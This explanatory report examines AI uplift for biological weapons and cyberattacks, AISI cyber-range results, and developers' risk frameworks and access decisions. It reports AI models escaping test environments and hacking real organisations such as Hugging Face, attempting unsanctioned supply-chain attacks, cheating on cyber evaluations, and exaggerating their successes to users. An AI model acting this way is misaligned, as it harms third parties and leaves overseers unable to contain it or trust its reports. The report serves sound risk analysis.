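Anthropic's testers found that people with more expertise got more out of the model on scientific tasks. It was poor at open-ended exploration and at recovering from serious errors, so it relied on users who could do both. Anthropic's CB-1 threshold is the ability to significantly help people with only basic training make known weapons. Anthropic treated the model as having reached this threshold, but admitted that it was hard to say with full confidence whether it had.

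On 1 September 2026, Anthropic reached a similar conclusion about the next version, Mythos 5.1. It judged "with some uncertainty" that the model met the CB-1 threshold but not CB-2. It released the public version, Claude Fable 5.1, with the same biological safeguards as before.

Anthropic sold the model and also designed and interpreted these tests, though it used outside experts as well. A company would normally have a commercial reason to find its model safe, so Anthropic's admission of danger has some credibility. But it also benefits from a reputation for caution and from the impression that its models are exceptionally capable.

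AI models trained on biological data raise related concerns. Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* reported that researchers at Stanford University and the Arc Institute used two such models to design complete genomes for viruses that attack bacteria, and that 16 of the designs infected and killed *E. coli*. These viruses don't infect people, and skilled scientists had to make and test them. Still, the work is direct evidence that AI can contribute to new biological designs that work outside a computer.

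### Is practical skill still the bottleneck?

Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who studied the American and Soviet biological weapons programmes by interviewing people who had worked in them, thinks outsiders underestimate the importance of practical skill. In Hear This Idea's *Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley on Barriers to Bioweapons*, a podcast interview, she objects to the assumption that biological weapons are easy to make because the materials and equipment are on sale. She says the difficulty lies in knowledge that is hard to pass from one person to another. Access to materials and equipment was never the main barrier, in her view, because legitimate laboratories use the same things.

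Her argument puts less weight on materials than Olvera's, which counts sourcing them among the difficult steps. Suitable laboratories are also hard for most people to use without attracting attention. Both arguments imply that a beginner with a model's written advice would still be far from having a weapon, and the low success rates in Active Site's trial support them.

The Belfer Center, a research centre at Harvard, argues instead that models can already substitute for some knowledge that people used to acquire over decades of experience, and it sees these lower barriers as the most immediate danger. The virology scores support this up to a point, since diagnosing a failed experiment was once a typical example of tacit knowledge. A model may be able to explain why the cells died, but it can't give the user manual skill. The disagreement about Active Site's trial is over how much of the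 barrier is knowledge and how much is manual practice.

Another reply is that the trial studied the wrong people. A trained biologist already has the practical skills, can spot a bad answer, and may lack only specialised knowledge from another field. A model could help such a person a lot while doing little for a beginner. In June 2026, Anthropic considered the uplift from Sonnet 5, a less capable model, limited for people who could not otherwise develop such weapons, but was uncertain how much it might speed up the work of people with existing expertise.

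Which group matters more depends on how many people in each want to cause harm. Suppose 1,000 untrained people each have a 1 in 10,000 chance of making a weapon, and a model multiplies that chance by 1.4. The expected number of weapons rises from 0.1 to 0.14. If ten trained teams each have a 5 per cent chance and a model doubles it, the expected number rises from 0.5 to 1, a much larger increase from far fewer people. But if a better model gave each beginner a 1 in 1,000 chance, the expected number from beginners would rise by 0.9, more than the rise of 0.5 from the trained teams.

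These numbers are invented, and nobody has good real ones. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* explains that biological attacks are rare and that people with the motive seldom have the skill. David Manheim, who founded a nonprofit concerned with long-term risks, told the publication that "most people don't want to do terrorism". Dario Amodei fears that enough people do, and that cheap access to intelligence would eventually let one of them kill millions. The rarity of past attacks supports Manheim's point about motive, but it is weaker evidence against Amodei's scenario, because a lack of skill may have stopped some people who had the motive.

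A trial with experts would help but would be considerably harder to run than one with beginners. According to the METR post, experts are difficult to recruit, success is hard to define when the task is to invent something new, and research with possible military uses needs closer supervision. Active Site's trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year to prepare and run. Money may be the smaller obstacle, since the UK set up an AI Biosecurity Lab in late 2026 with £100 million from the government and up to £200 million from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Hindustan Times. That would pay for many such trials, though two of the companies with the most at stake in the results would be among the lab's funders.

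## How much do current models add to the danger of cyberattack?

Hacking is easier to test than weapon-making, because a tester can build a computer network, let a model attack it and see whether the attack works. In these tests, the best models of late 2026 take over well-protected simulated networks without human help. In real attacks, people have mostly used models to exploit familiar weaknesses faster and more cheaply, and the recorded damage is smaller than the test results would suggest. Sceptics cite the limited damage so far, while people who are more worried cite what models can do in tests.

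### How a cyber range works

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models, has tracked their hacking skill since 2023. Its simpler tests are capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model must exploit a weakness in a system to retrieve hidden data. The British science ministry's announcement *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* reports that models' success on apprentice-level cyber tasks rose from under 9 per cent in 2023 to around 50 per cent in 2025. No model had solved an expert-level challenge before April 2025. A year later, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview solved 73 per cent of them, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*.

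These challenges test one skill at a time, but an intruder in a company's network has to combine dozens. AISI tests that combination with cyber ranges, which are simulated networks of machines, services and weaknesses. The tester gives the model a goal, a starting computer loaded with standard security-testing software, and a budget of tokens, the short pieces of text that models read and write. The model repeatedly issues a command, reads the result and decides what to do next, until it reaches the goal or runs out of tokens.

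One of AISI's ranges, "The Last Ones", simulates an attack on a company. According to *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), the model has to steal sensitive data from a protected internal database, and testers score its progress through 32 steps grouped into nine milestones. AISI estimates that the whole attack would take a human about 20 hours. The model starts with access to the network, and AISI planted the weaknesses itself, so a route to the goal certainly exists, whereas a real attacker may not have one.

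### Results from the spring of 2026

Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete The Last Ones, a 32-step attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. A later version of Mythos Preview completed the whole attack in 6 of 10 attempts. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did so in 3 of 10, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*.

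Ten attempts are too few to rank the models. Three successes in ten are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 7 to 65 per cent, and six in ten with anywhere from about 26 to 88 per cent. The later Mythos Preview may not be much better at this attack than the earlier one. The results do show that a model can complete the attack, which a single success would have been enough to show.

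AISI's other range at the time, "Cooling Tower", simulates an attack on an industrial control system. The first version of Mythos Preview failed because it got stuck among the ordinary office computers, so AISI could not conclude that the model was bad at attacking industrial equipment. The later version succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts. An assessment done before release can therefore mislead people who rely on it after the model is updated under the same name.

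AISI concluded from The Last Ones that Mythos Preview could at least attack "small, weakly defended and vulnerable" company systems once someone had given it access to the network. AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended one. The model was still making progress when it reached its 100-million-token limit, so an attacker with more money or time might have got further.

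### How fast the ability is growing

To measure how fast models are improving, AISI estimates how long a set of narrower tasks would take a human expert, then finds the task length at which a model succeeds 80 per cent of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, that length was 16 minutes. In November 2025, AISI estimated that this length was doubling every 8 months for the best models. By February 2026, it had revised the doubling time to 4.7 months. At the revised rate, the length grows by a factor of about 5.9 in a year, compared with about 2.8 at the earlier rate.

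Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends, and AISI could not tell whether they marked a faster trend or a one-off jump. Part of the difficulty was that the tasks were too easy to show how much the models could do. Only six would take an expert eight hours or more, and the longest would take twelve. Mythos Preview solved all six every time, and GPT-5.5 solved five every time, even though AISI limited both models to 2.5 million tokens per task.

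The estimates have other weaknesses. AISI timed human experts on only a little over a third of the tasks and relied on expert guesses for the rest. In July 2026, AISI reported finding models cheating in all of its cyber evaluations, which inflates their scores if the testers miss it. The tight token limit, by contrast, makes the models look weaker than they are. Still, the February estimate of the doubling time stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any single model is left out, and METR's figures for software tasks imply a doubling time of 4.2 months. It is fairly safe to say that the ability has been doubling in months rather than years on self-contained tasks, though AISI warns that the curve is not a forecast.

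AISI also thinks hacking ability is increasingly a by-product of general improvements in autonomy and programming, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. If so, a developer can't prevent its model from gaining the ability just by not teaching it to hack, and competitors' models will gain it even if their developers don't intend it.

### Zero Energy

On 1 December 2026, AISI published results from a much harder range called Zero Energy. It simulates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* lists some of the protections: three separate sections for different parts of the business, signed or encrypted internal traffic, a dedicated computer for administrators, and software that watches individual machines for attacks. The model's goal was to gain administrative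 control of the Windows systems in the research section.

AISI spent five months building the range with SpecterOps, an American security company, and deliberately included no route to the goal. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the British agency that advises organisations on cyber defence, reviewed the design and found no complete route, according to Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido*. Two OpenAI models solved the range. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reported that AISI had predicted no model released in 2026 would do so.

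| Model | Successes in completed runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

An unrelated technical fault cut short a twelfth run by GPT-6 Astra. The "5 hours" in the headline of Anews' *OpenAIs GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UKs toughest cyber test in just 5 hours* (2026) refers to GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run, which took 5 hours and 18 minutes and used about $50 worth of tokens. Twelve successes in a row are stronger evidence than three in ten. A model with a true success rate of 78 per cent would succeed twelve times in a row only about one time in twenty, so the true rate under these conditions is probably above 78 per cent.

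How the models succeeded may matter more than how often they did. AISI reported that they formed hypotheses about the protected systems, designed experiments to test those hypotheses, and built or repaired their own tools, which it had not seen in its earlier ranges. A model might complete a range with planted weaknesses by recognising standard ones and applying standard techniques, but that explanation is much less likely when the builders knew of no route through the range.

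The jump from no successes to only successes probably exaggerates how much better the Astra models are, because an attempt on a range counts as a success only if the model reaches the end. Moderate gains at each hard step multiply, as they do with the steps towards a biological weapon. Tests with more levels of difficulty show a smaller, though still large, gain. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an evaluation by the security company Irregular, which tests models for their developers, found that average success on multi-stage attack scenarios rose from 27 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol to 59 per cent for GPT-6 Astra. On another set of tasks, in which models look for unknown flaws in real software and hardware, success on the "hard" challenges rose from 17 to 39 per cent. Neither model solved any of the "elite" challenges.

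OpenAI has published similar evidence. It had doubts about one public benchmark because its answers might have been in Astra's training data, so the company built a new test from 20 serious flaws in browser software that had become public more recently. During that test, Astra found and exploited two previously unreported flaws.

### From a simulated network to a real one

AISI tested both Astra models with their cyber safeguards switched off, so the results don't show what an ordinary customer can get them to do. OpenAI has said that the public version of GPT-6.2 Astra has stricter limits and requires separate verification for cybersecurity functions, according to UNIAN's *GPT-6.2 Astra від OpenAI розв'язала найскладнішу кіберзадачу за п'ять годин і $50*, a Ukrainian news report. OpenAI also reported that GPT-6 Astra resists jailbreaks much better than GPT-5.6 Sol. These safeguards offer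 real protection against most criminals, but they would not help if a thief copied the weights or if the model attacked something while its developer was testing it. The NCSC also expects open-weight models with comparable skills during 2027.

The lack of human defenders weakens the inference more. Zero Energy had automated protection on its machines, but no security team to investigate an alarm or disconnect a compromised computer. Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, thinks attacks like these would be detectable, but detection helps only if defenders react in time, so the speed of an attack matters. If a security team had a 10 per cent chance of catching an intruder in any given hour, an attack lasting 42.6 hours, GPT-6 Astra's median, would escape detection about 1 per cent of the time. One lasting 15.4 hours would escape about 20 per cent of the time, and one as fast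 as the quickest run about 57 per cent. The 10 per cent is invented, and a noisy attack would be easier to catch than a quiet one. But if nobody at an organisation looks at alarms overnight or at weekends, a model has many hours to work as freely as it did in the range.

AISI had also turned off a set of Windows protections, including one that guards stored login details, because they worked poorly with its method of simulating the machines. The systems lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards. A company with those protections on and its updates installed would be harder to attack, but the range can't measure how much harder. However, the outdated software helped the models less than it would help a real attacker, because AISI kept the models off the internet, where they could have looked up recently published flaws.

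An error in a router's setup also gave the models an advantage that AISI had not intended. They could reach internal systems without first breaking into the machines that faced the outside world. Mathur, in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, quotes AISI's description of this starting point as "assumed compromise", though the models still had no login details. Reports that the models "broke into" the network are therefore overstated, because the test shows what a model can do once it can already reach internal systems.

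That limits the finding, but it still matters because attackers can get into a network in many ways. According to ITPro's *‘AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had’*, 88 per cent of incidents at large organisations in the NCSC's latest annual report began with phishing, misuse of a valid account, a remote-access service, or a flaw in an internet-facing application. A criminal who has bought a stolen password could leave the rest of the attack to a model. AISI plans to test future models from both outside and inside the network, which should show how much the router error mattered.

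Zero Energy was smaller and tidier than most company networks, with no cloud services, no forgotten servers and no employees. This could bias the result in either direction. A large company would give a model more to search and might have cloud protections that the range lacked, but it would also have more neglected machines and more people to deceive. An attacker who controls the research machines is well placed for theft or sabotage but has not yet committed either.

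AISI regards its results as a minimum because it thinks better supporting software, a larger budget or a person steering the model could improve them. It did not use the range to measure uplift, which is how much the models would help a human attacker. A model that carries out the whole attack alone must add a great deal for a beginner, who could not do it at all. An intelligence service that already employs skilled hackers might gain mostly speed and scale.

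In Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities*, the NCSC's Haigh cautioned that the results do not prove that AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation or evade a capable security team. But he said the simulated network may still be more secure than many real ones, and he thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some share of British company networks on their own. The NCSC advised organisations to treat any cyber risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as probably out of date.

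Even if "some share" is small, the danger could be serious, because the attempts are so cheap. At $168 a run, an attacker would spend about $168,000 on tokens to try 1,000 companies' networks. If 2 per cent of the attempts succeeded, the attacker would control 20 networks at a cost of $8,400 each. The 2 per cent is a guess, and a real attacker would have other expenses and would have to get past OpenAI's safeguards. A human team needs days of skilled work for each target, so it could not try as many.

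### What attackers have done with models

In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed that a group it believed to be working for the Chinese state had used Claude in an espionage campaign. The group targeted about thirty organisations worldwide, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and broke into a small number of them. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the work, while people chose the targets and made a few important decisions. It also found that Claude had exaggerated its successes, sometimes claiming to have obtained login details that did not work. These figures are Anthropic's own, and the share of work done by a model does not measure uplift, because a state's hackers might have broken into the same organisations without it. But the campaign shows that attackers were already delegating most of an operation to a model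 five months before Mythos Preview.

Ordinary criminals followed, and the NCSC reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks from September 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears*. Many involved programs that connect a model to conventional hacking tools and let it plan, check and adapt its attempts. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Shares Guidance to Tackle Agentic Threat From ARTEX-Like Tools*, some of these programs began as legitimate products for testing a company's own defences, and criminals often run them with open-weight models or with access bought from illegal resellers. Some victims temporarily lost services, and others were left with compromised systems that attackers could return to.

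The NCSC found that these attacks exploited old weaknesses, such as default passwords and badly configured systems. The tools gave criminals no new abilities, but their attacks had become faster, more persistent and cheaper. Unlike the danger in Zero Energy, this one does not require a highly capable model, and the safeguards on the best closed models do little to stop it.

The British Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), which pays benefits and state pensions, announced disruption to its online services on 27 November 2026 and later confirmed that a cyberattack had caused it. The prime minister, Andy Burnham, told a parliamentary committee that AI tools appeared to have enabled the attack, but he spoke before any forensic finding, and the government has not named the attackers or the tools. DWP said that regular payments continued and that it had seen no evidence of lost customer data.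 It restored its online platform for Universal Credit, a benefit that millions of people claim, in stages. The attack is weak evidence of the danger from current models until investigators confirm the role of AI. If they do, it will be one of the clearest cases so far of a model contributing to the disruption of an important public service.

### Attacks that nobody ordered

Some striking incidents in 2026 had no human attacker. In July, OpenAI was testing GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger unreleased model on hacking problems, with some of their refusals relaxed. The models escaped from the test environment, reached the internet and broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. Forrester, a research firm, says the aim of the attack was to get the answers to the test. But METR, which investigated the incident, thought the agents were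 mainly trying to find out how the test would score them. It found that about 700 of roughly 1,200 agents had taken part.

Anthropic, Meta and Google have also had breaches during evaluations they had misconfigured. Anthropic disclosed at the end of July that its models had broken into three outside organisations since April, and that harmful code from one model had run on 15 systems. Chan and Ortutay (2026) report in *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk* that one of Meta's models hacked another company shortly before Zuckerberg published his August essay in favour of open AI. UNIAN lists the Australian health ministry and US government websites among the real systems that agents have attacked after leaving their test environments. The Australian target was a portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme.

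AISI, which tests AI models for the British government, found during one of its own routine cyber evaluations that agents had taken "sustained, unsanctioned action directed at real people and organisations". It later examined why Claude Mythos 5 had attempted a supply-chain attack, which means tampering with software that other people will install. In simulations, AISI found that GPT-6 Astra did this without permission more often than OpenAI's earlier models.

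None of these incidents is publicly known to have caused losses near the $1 billion that California's law treats as catastrophic. They do address part of the objection that a range is unrealistic, because Hugging Face was a working technology company with the users and clutter that Zero Energy lacked. GPT-5.6 Sol took part in that attack and later failed every run of Zero Energy, so a model that fails a hard range may still be able to do damage elsewhere. The incidents are less informative about criminals, because the agents had relaxed refusals, expert-built software around them and far more computing power than most gangs could afford.

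### The case that the danger is exaggerated

When Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview to about 50 companies in April 2026, some critics called the limits overblown or a publicity move, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*. The article also describes tests by XBOW, a company that looks for security flaws for clients. XBOW found that Mythos Preview missed 42 per cent fewer vulnerabilities than Opus 4.6, and called it a major advance. But the model did much worse on some tasks that required judgement, such as deciding whether a command was safe to run. XBOW also found that giving GPT-5.5 more time often produced equal or better results for less money. On that evidence, Mythos Preview added less to what was already available than its reputation suggested, though GPT-5.5 was one of the two strongest models AISI had tested.

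*Assessing Meta’s Muse Spark Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, by the company Irregular, also supports a more general version of the sceptics' view. It reports that Muse Spark, a Meta model released in April 2026, handled well-known attack techniques one at a time and solved four of six hard or expert-level tasks at least once. The model could not complete a whole attack scenario because it did not reliably use what it learned in one phase to plan the next. Irregular concluded that Muse Spark "does not materially alter the cyber threat landscape in its current form", but thought it might still offer some help to a skilled operator with a narrow task.

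The Muse Spark assessment's conclusion follows from its results, but it covers one model at one time. Irregular used the same family of attack scenarios to test OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which succeeded in 59 per cent of them on average. A developer can fairly cite the assessment to justify releasing Muse Spark, but not as evidence about "current models" in December 2026. Irregular did the assessment as part of a new collaboration with Meta, so it was not disinterested, although it was willing to report much higher scores for OpenAI's model.

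Attackers' behaviour gives sceptics better evidence. *NCSC Annual Review*, a summary by the British technology trade association techUK, reports that most successful attacks still rely on known flaws, weak passwords and deception. ICAEW (2026), a professional body for accountants, observed that incidents in the first seven months of the year had followed the expected trends. So far, events have roughly matched the NCSC's earlier forecast that AI would make attacks more numerous and more damaging up to 2027 by improving existing methods rather than creating new ones.

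Official counts don't show whether attacks are becoming more common. The NCSC recorded 80 nationally significant incidents in the year to August 2026. Its chief executive, Richard Horne, told a conference during that year that the agency was handling four a week, a rate of about 200 a year (The Record, *UK cyber agency handling four major incidents a week*, 2026). The two figures may measure different things, so they can't support a claim that AI has had no effect or that it has caused a surge in attacks.

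### Is the harm so far good evidence about the present danger?

The record of harm is good evidence of what usually limits attackers. If most of them succeed with old passwords and unpatched flaws, they have little need for a model that can do original security research, and better models will add to the danger mainly by helping them find more easy targets. Horne expects this in ITPro's *The NCSC says AI-powered cyber attacks are coming for UK firms*, where he warns of a possible "unprecedented rise in the number of cyber incidents" caused by long-tolerated weaknesses rather than new kinds of attack.

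The record so far is poor evidence about the strongest models because they are so new. OpenAI began to release GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 and GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November. If models of this ability caused one disaster a year on average, three months would still pass without one about 78 per cent of the time, so a quiet autumn is likely whether or not the models are dangerous. Three quiet years would be much more informative, since the chance of that at the same rate is only about 5 per cent, but developers would have replaced the models several times by then.

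Attackers also need time to adopt a new tool. Criminal use of automated hacking programs became noticeable to the NCSC only in the autumn of 2026, although models had been able to do much of that work for a year or more. Some harm stays hidden because victims of successful spying don't know it happened, and victims who do notice often can't tell whether a person or a model typed the commands. Anthropic could discover the 2025 espionage campaign only because the attackers were using its service.

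Precautions have probably also prevented some harm. If few criminals have misused the most capable closed models, that may be because Anthropic and OpenAI limited who could use them and monitored those who did. A developer can reasonably cite a low rate of misuse as evidence for its safeguards, but not as evidence that the model would be harmless without them.

Defenders have also been using the models, which may have limited the damage. Logan Graham, who leads security testing for Anthropic's programme of early access to Mythos Preview, said participating organisations had found many thousands of serious vulnerabilities in a few weeks, sometimes double what they would normally find in a year. An NCSC official told Expert Insights (*Frontier AI Models Are An Opportunity For Security Teams*) that the government was finding flaws that would previously have taken weeks or months to discover.

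But finding a flaw is only part of the work, and the NCSC doubts that defenders can automate the rest as quickly as attackers can. Dave Chismon, a senior technologist at the agency, calls this an "inconvenient truth" in ITPro's *NCSC talks up agents for cyber defense* and argues that the obstacles are mostly organisational. A hospital, for example, has to make sure that an automatic repair won't shut down a system its doctors need, while a criminal who breaks something by accident can move on to the next target.

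## How do developers turn a risk assessment into a decision on access?

Leading developers decide who may use a model by comparing its test results with a framework they wrote beforehand. They choose which threats to look for, set capability thresholds, test the model with its safeguards off, test the safeguards, and estimate the remaining risk. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all publish such frameworks. The test results rarely settle the decision on their own, because someone still has to judge how much risk and uncertainty to accept.

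### Choosing the threats

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework Version 2* (2025) tracks three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI that speeds up its own improvement. The first version also covered persuasion. According to *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI now handles persuasion through other rules, such as limits on political campaigning. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz found the company's reasons for the change unconvincing. He quoted the first version's top level, which described a model persuasive enough to make almost anyone act against their own interests. A hostile government could do a lot of damage with such a model, but persuasiveness alone would no longer put it over any of OpenAI's thresholds.

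Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, one for misbehaving AI in sensitive settings, and one for automated research. It has none for hacking, and neither did the February 2026 version. When Anthropic restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 because of the model's hacking skill, no threshold in the policy required it to.

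Under its 2025 Frontier AI Framework, Meta listed catastrophic outcomes in cybersecurity and in chemical and biological weapons, worked out how different attackers might use a model to cause them, and set thresholds by how much the model would help. In April 2026 it replaced this with the Advanced AI Scaling Framework, which also covers loss of control (*Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI*, 2026). Starting from the outcome keeps attention on the whole attack and not just on test scores, but it depends on someone imagining the right attack. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) describes methods for anticipating misuse as immature, partly because a model's abilities depend on how people prompt it and which tools they connect to it.

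### What each threshold means

Anthropic labels its two weapons thresholds CB-1 and CB-2 in its model assessments. OpenAI applies its High and Critical levels to every area it tracks.

| Threshold | Meaning | What it triggers | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: High | The model could amplify existing routes to severe harm | Sufficient safeguards before release | Management, advised by an internal safety group |
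| OpenAI: Critical | The model could open unprecedented new routes to severe harm | Sufficient safeguards during development as well | The same |
| Anthropic: CB-1 | The model could significantly help people with basic technical training make and use weapons that could cause a catastrophe | Filters, vetting of users exempt from them, rewards for finding jailbreaks, security for the weights | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer |
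| Anthropic: CB-2 | The model could replace the scarce experts needed to develop new weapons as deadly as COVID-19 | Protections at least as strong, covering more uses, and advice to governments on specific threats | The same |
| Meta | Depends on how far the model would help someone carry out a threat Meta has identified | Further safeguards, and release only if the model meets Meta's standards | Not named in Meta's announcement |

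None of OpenAI's or Anthropic's thresholds forbids release outright. Either company can release a model that is well past a threshold to the public if it judges the safeguards good enough.

The exact wording of a threshold can matter as much as the test results. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), a model reached the threshold for novel weapons if it could significantly help, for example, a moderately resourced team with expert backing cause damage far beyond that of COVID-19. In May, Anthropic made the threshold easier to reach by lowering the required damage to the level of COVID-19. It also made the threshold harder to reach by requiring the model to do work that would otherwise need one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists.

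The change may have mattered in June, when Anthropic placed Mythos 5 below CB-2. Under the February wording, the model's help to expert teams might have been enough to reach CB-2 if the weapons were sufficiently destructive. Anthropic (2026) said the change was meant to track more closely the threat it was worried about, and the timing doesn't prove any other motive. Still, a threshold doesn't tightly bind a company that can rewrite it weeks before applying it.

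In the new wording, Anthropic suggests comparing the model's help with what a team could do using only the best AI of 2023. This is stricter than it looks because the baseline stays fixed. It avoids the problem with OpenAI's reasoning about GPT-2, in which each release made the next one seem to add less.

*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critic's commentary, noted that OpenAI had not yet specified how it would respond to a model at the Critical level. This became a practical problem sixteen months later, when OpenAI suspected that its Astra model had reached that level for cybersecurity. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, the company had to work out its safeguards while developing the model, and by then it was rewriting the framework. The new monitoring added a computing overhead of about 20 per cent.

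### From test results to a decision

Developers test a model with its refusals turned off to measure what it can do, including tasks it would normally refuse. These tests can underestimate the model if testers don't do enough to draw out its abilities. In 2024, Anthropic admitted that some of its evaluations had lacked basic techniques, such as letting the model reason before it answered or picking the best of several attempts. It thought the resulting underestimate was probably small.

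Developers test the safeguards separately, by having people or other models try to get forbidden help from the finished product. Anthropic pays outsiders who find jailbreaks. It reported in *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* that it had met its goal of building an internal method that finds jailbreaks at least as well as all those outsiders combined. It tested the method against the results of bounty programmes that ran from April to September 2026. Anthropic wanted such a method because a state-sponsored team may be far more skilled than its bounty hunters, but matching or beating the bounty hunters doesn't show that the filters would stop such a team.

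The developer must then judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Anthropic does this in a risk report every three to six months, which must explain why the benefits justify that risk. Meta's 2025 framework also took benefits into account. Ziosi and colleagues write that in conventional risk management, an organisation sets its criteria for acceptable risk during planning, before it analyses any particular danger. AI developers also set criteria in advance, but mostly in words rather than numbers. OpenAI requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk, and Anthropic recommends "a strong argument" that attackers will not become significantly more likely to succeed. Two careful people could read the same test results and disagree about whether a model meets either standard.

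Senior executives resolve such disagreements. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation and management decides, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board can oversee the decision. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee in charge of the policy, decide and then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body. If their decision relies heavily on the argument that competitors' models are already dangerous, the board and the trust must approve the risk report. This requirement is a useful check on the argument most open to abuse, but it is still internal to the company.

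### The range of access

Developers can keep a model secret, publish it, or choose an option in between. The main options differ in how much control the developer keeps. *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, by the AI company Thinking Machines, recommends widening access in stages and choosing "the most open option the evidence supports" at each stage.

| Who gets access | What they can do | What the developer can still do |
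|---|---|---|
| The developer's own staff | Use the model on company systems | Isolate it, monitor it and shut it down |
| Selected partners | Use it for agreed work, sometimes with fewer refusals | Choose each organisation, monitor its use and end its access |
| Vetted users | Get help that filters would deny to the public | Check who they are and what they want, and withdraw the exemption |
| Anyone, through an app or API | Send requests and receive filtered answers | Update the filters, repair jailbreaks and close accounts |
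| Customers with hosted fine-tuning | Train their own version on the developer's machines | Monitor the training and use, keep the outer filters, revoke access |
| Anyone who downloads the weights | Run and alter the model without limit | Nothing to copies already downloaded |

Suppose this time that no open-weight model comes close to Kestrel, the hypothetical model that finds and exploits unknown software flaws. Its developer begins with internal use. Even this carries risk, because a model this good at hacking might escape from a test, as OpenAI's models did in July 2026. OpenAI now trains its most advanced models without live internet access and requires one safety review before a model moves from research to employee use and another before it reaches customers, according to *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026).

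Kestrel's developer next offers the model, with most refusals turned off, to fifty software companies and power-grid operators so that they can find and fix flaws in their own systems. A dishonest employee or someone with a stolen password could still misuse the model, but the developer can monitor fifty customers closely. It then lets security researchers apply for access individually. In 2024, Anthropic published plans for a system of this kind that would assess applicants on how trustworthy they are and how beneficial their work is.

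Whether to offer Kestrel to the public through an API depends on how well its safeguards work. Testers got forbidden help from Kestrel in 3 attempts out of 1,000. Suppose 200 criminals sign up and the developer closes each account after 50 suspicious requests. If the attempts are independent, each criminal has about a 14 per cent chance of getting at least one forbidden answer, so about 28 of them will. If the developer closes accounts after five such requests, the number falls to about three. These figures are optimistic, because in practice a jailbreak that works once may work many times until the developer blocks it. But one answer is seldom enough to carry out an attack, and the developer can keep improving the filters, so it might reasonably decide to offer Kestrel to the public.

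Hosted fine-tuning is riskier than an ordinary API because a customer could train the model to stop refusing harmful requests. The developer can still inspect what the customer does and run a separate filter on the model's answers. Thinking Machines, which sells this service and so has an interest in recommending it, accepts that it allows worse misuse than an ordinary API, but says the misuse is less severe than what open weights allow.

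If the developer publishes the weights, all 200 criminals get Kestrel's full ability, as does everyone who downloads them later. A developer can therefore judge the same model safe enough for an API and too dangerous to publish, without contradiction. Publishing the weights would be less dangerous once Kestrel's partners have repaired the flaws it can find, and Thinking Machines argues for revisiting such decisions as defences improve.

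### How sure does a developer have to be?

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it "cannot rule out" that Astra had critical hacking ability. Although it had not shown that Astra had this ability, OpenAI treated the possibility as a reason to strengthen its monitoring and containment, according to *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). On 1 September, after more tests, OpenAI concluded that Astra met the threshold for critical ability because, with the right tools, it could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without step-by-step guidance.

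A developer can also reverse the burden of proof and release a model because nobody has shown that it is dangerous. Thinking Machines came closer to this when it published the weights of its Inkling models after outside testers had found no ability that would meaningfully add to the risk from existing open-weight models. The company had also fine-tuned the models to comply with harmful requests, which makes the lack of such a finding more informative.

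Suppose Kestrel's developer thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that the model could also help a beginner make a biological weapon. The developer runs tests that would detect this ability 70 per cent of the time and never give a false alarm. The tests find nothing. Out of 100 models in Kestrel's position, 10 would be dangerous, and the tests would miss 3 of them. The other 90 would be harmless and would all pass. The chance that Kestrel is dangerous is now 3 in 93, or about 3 per cent.

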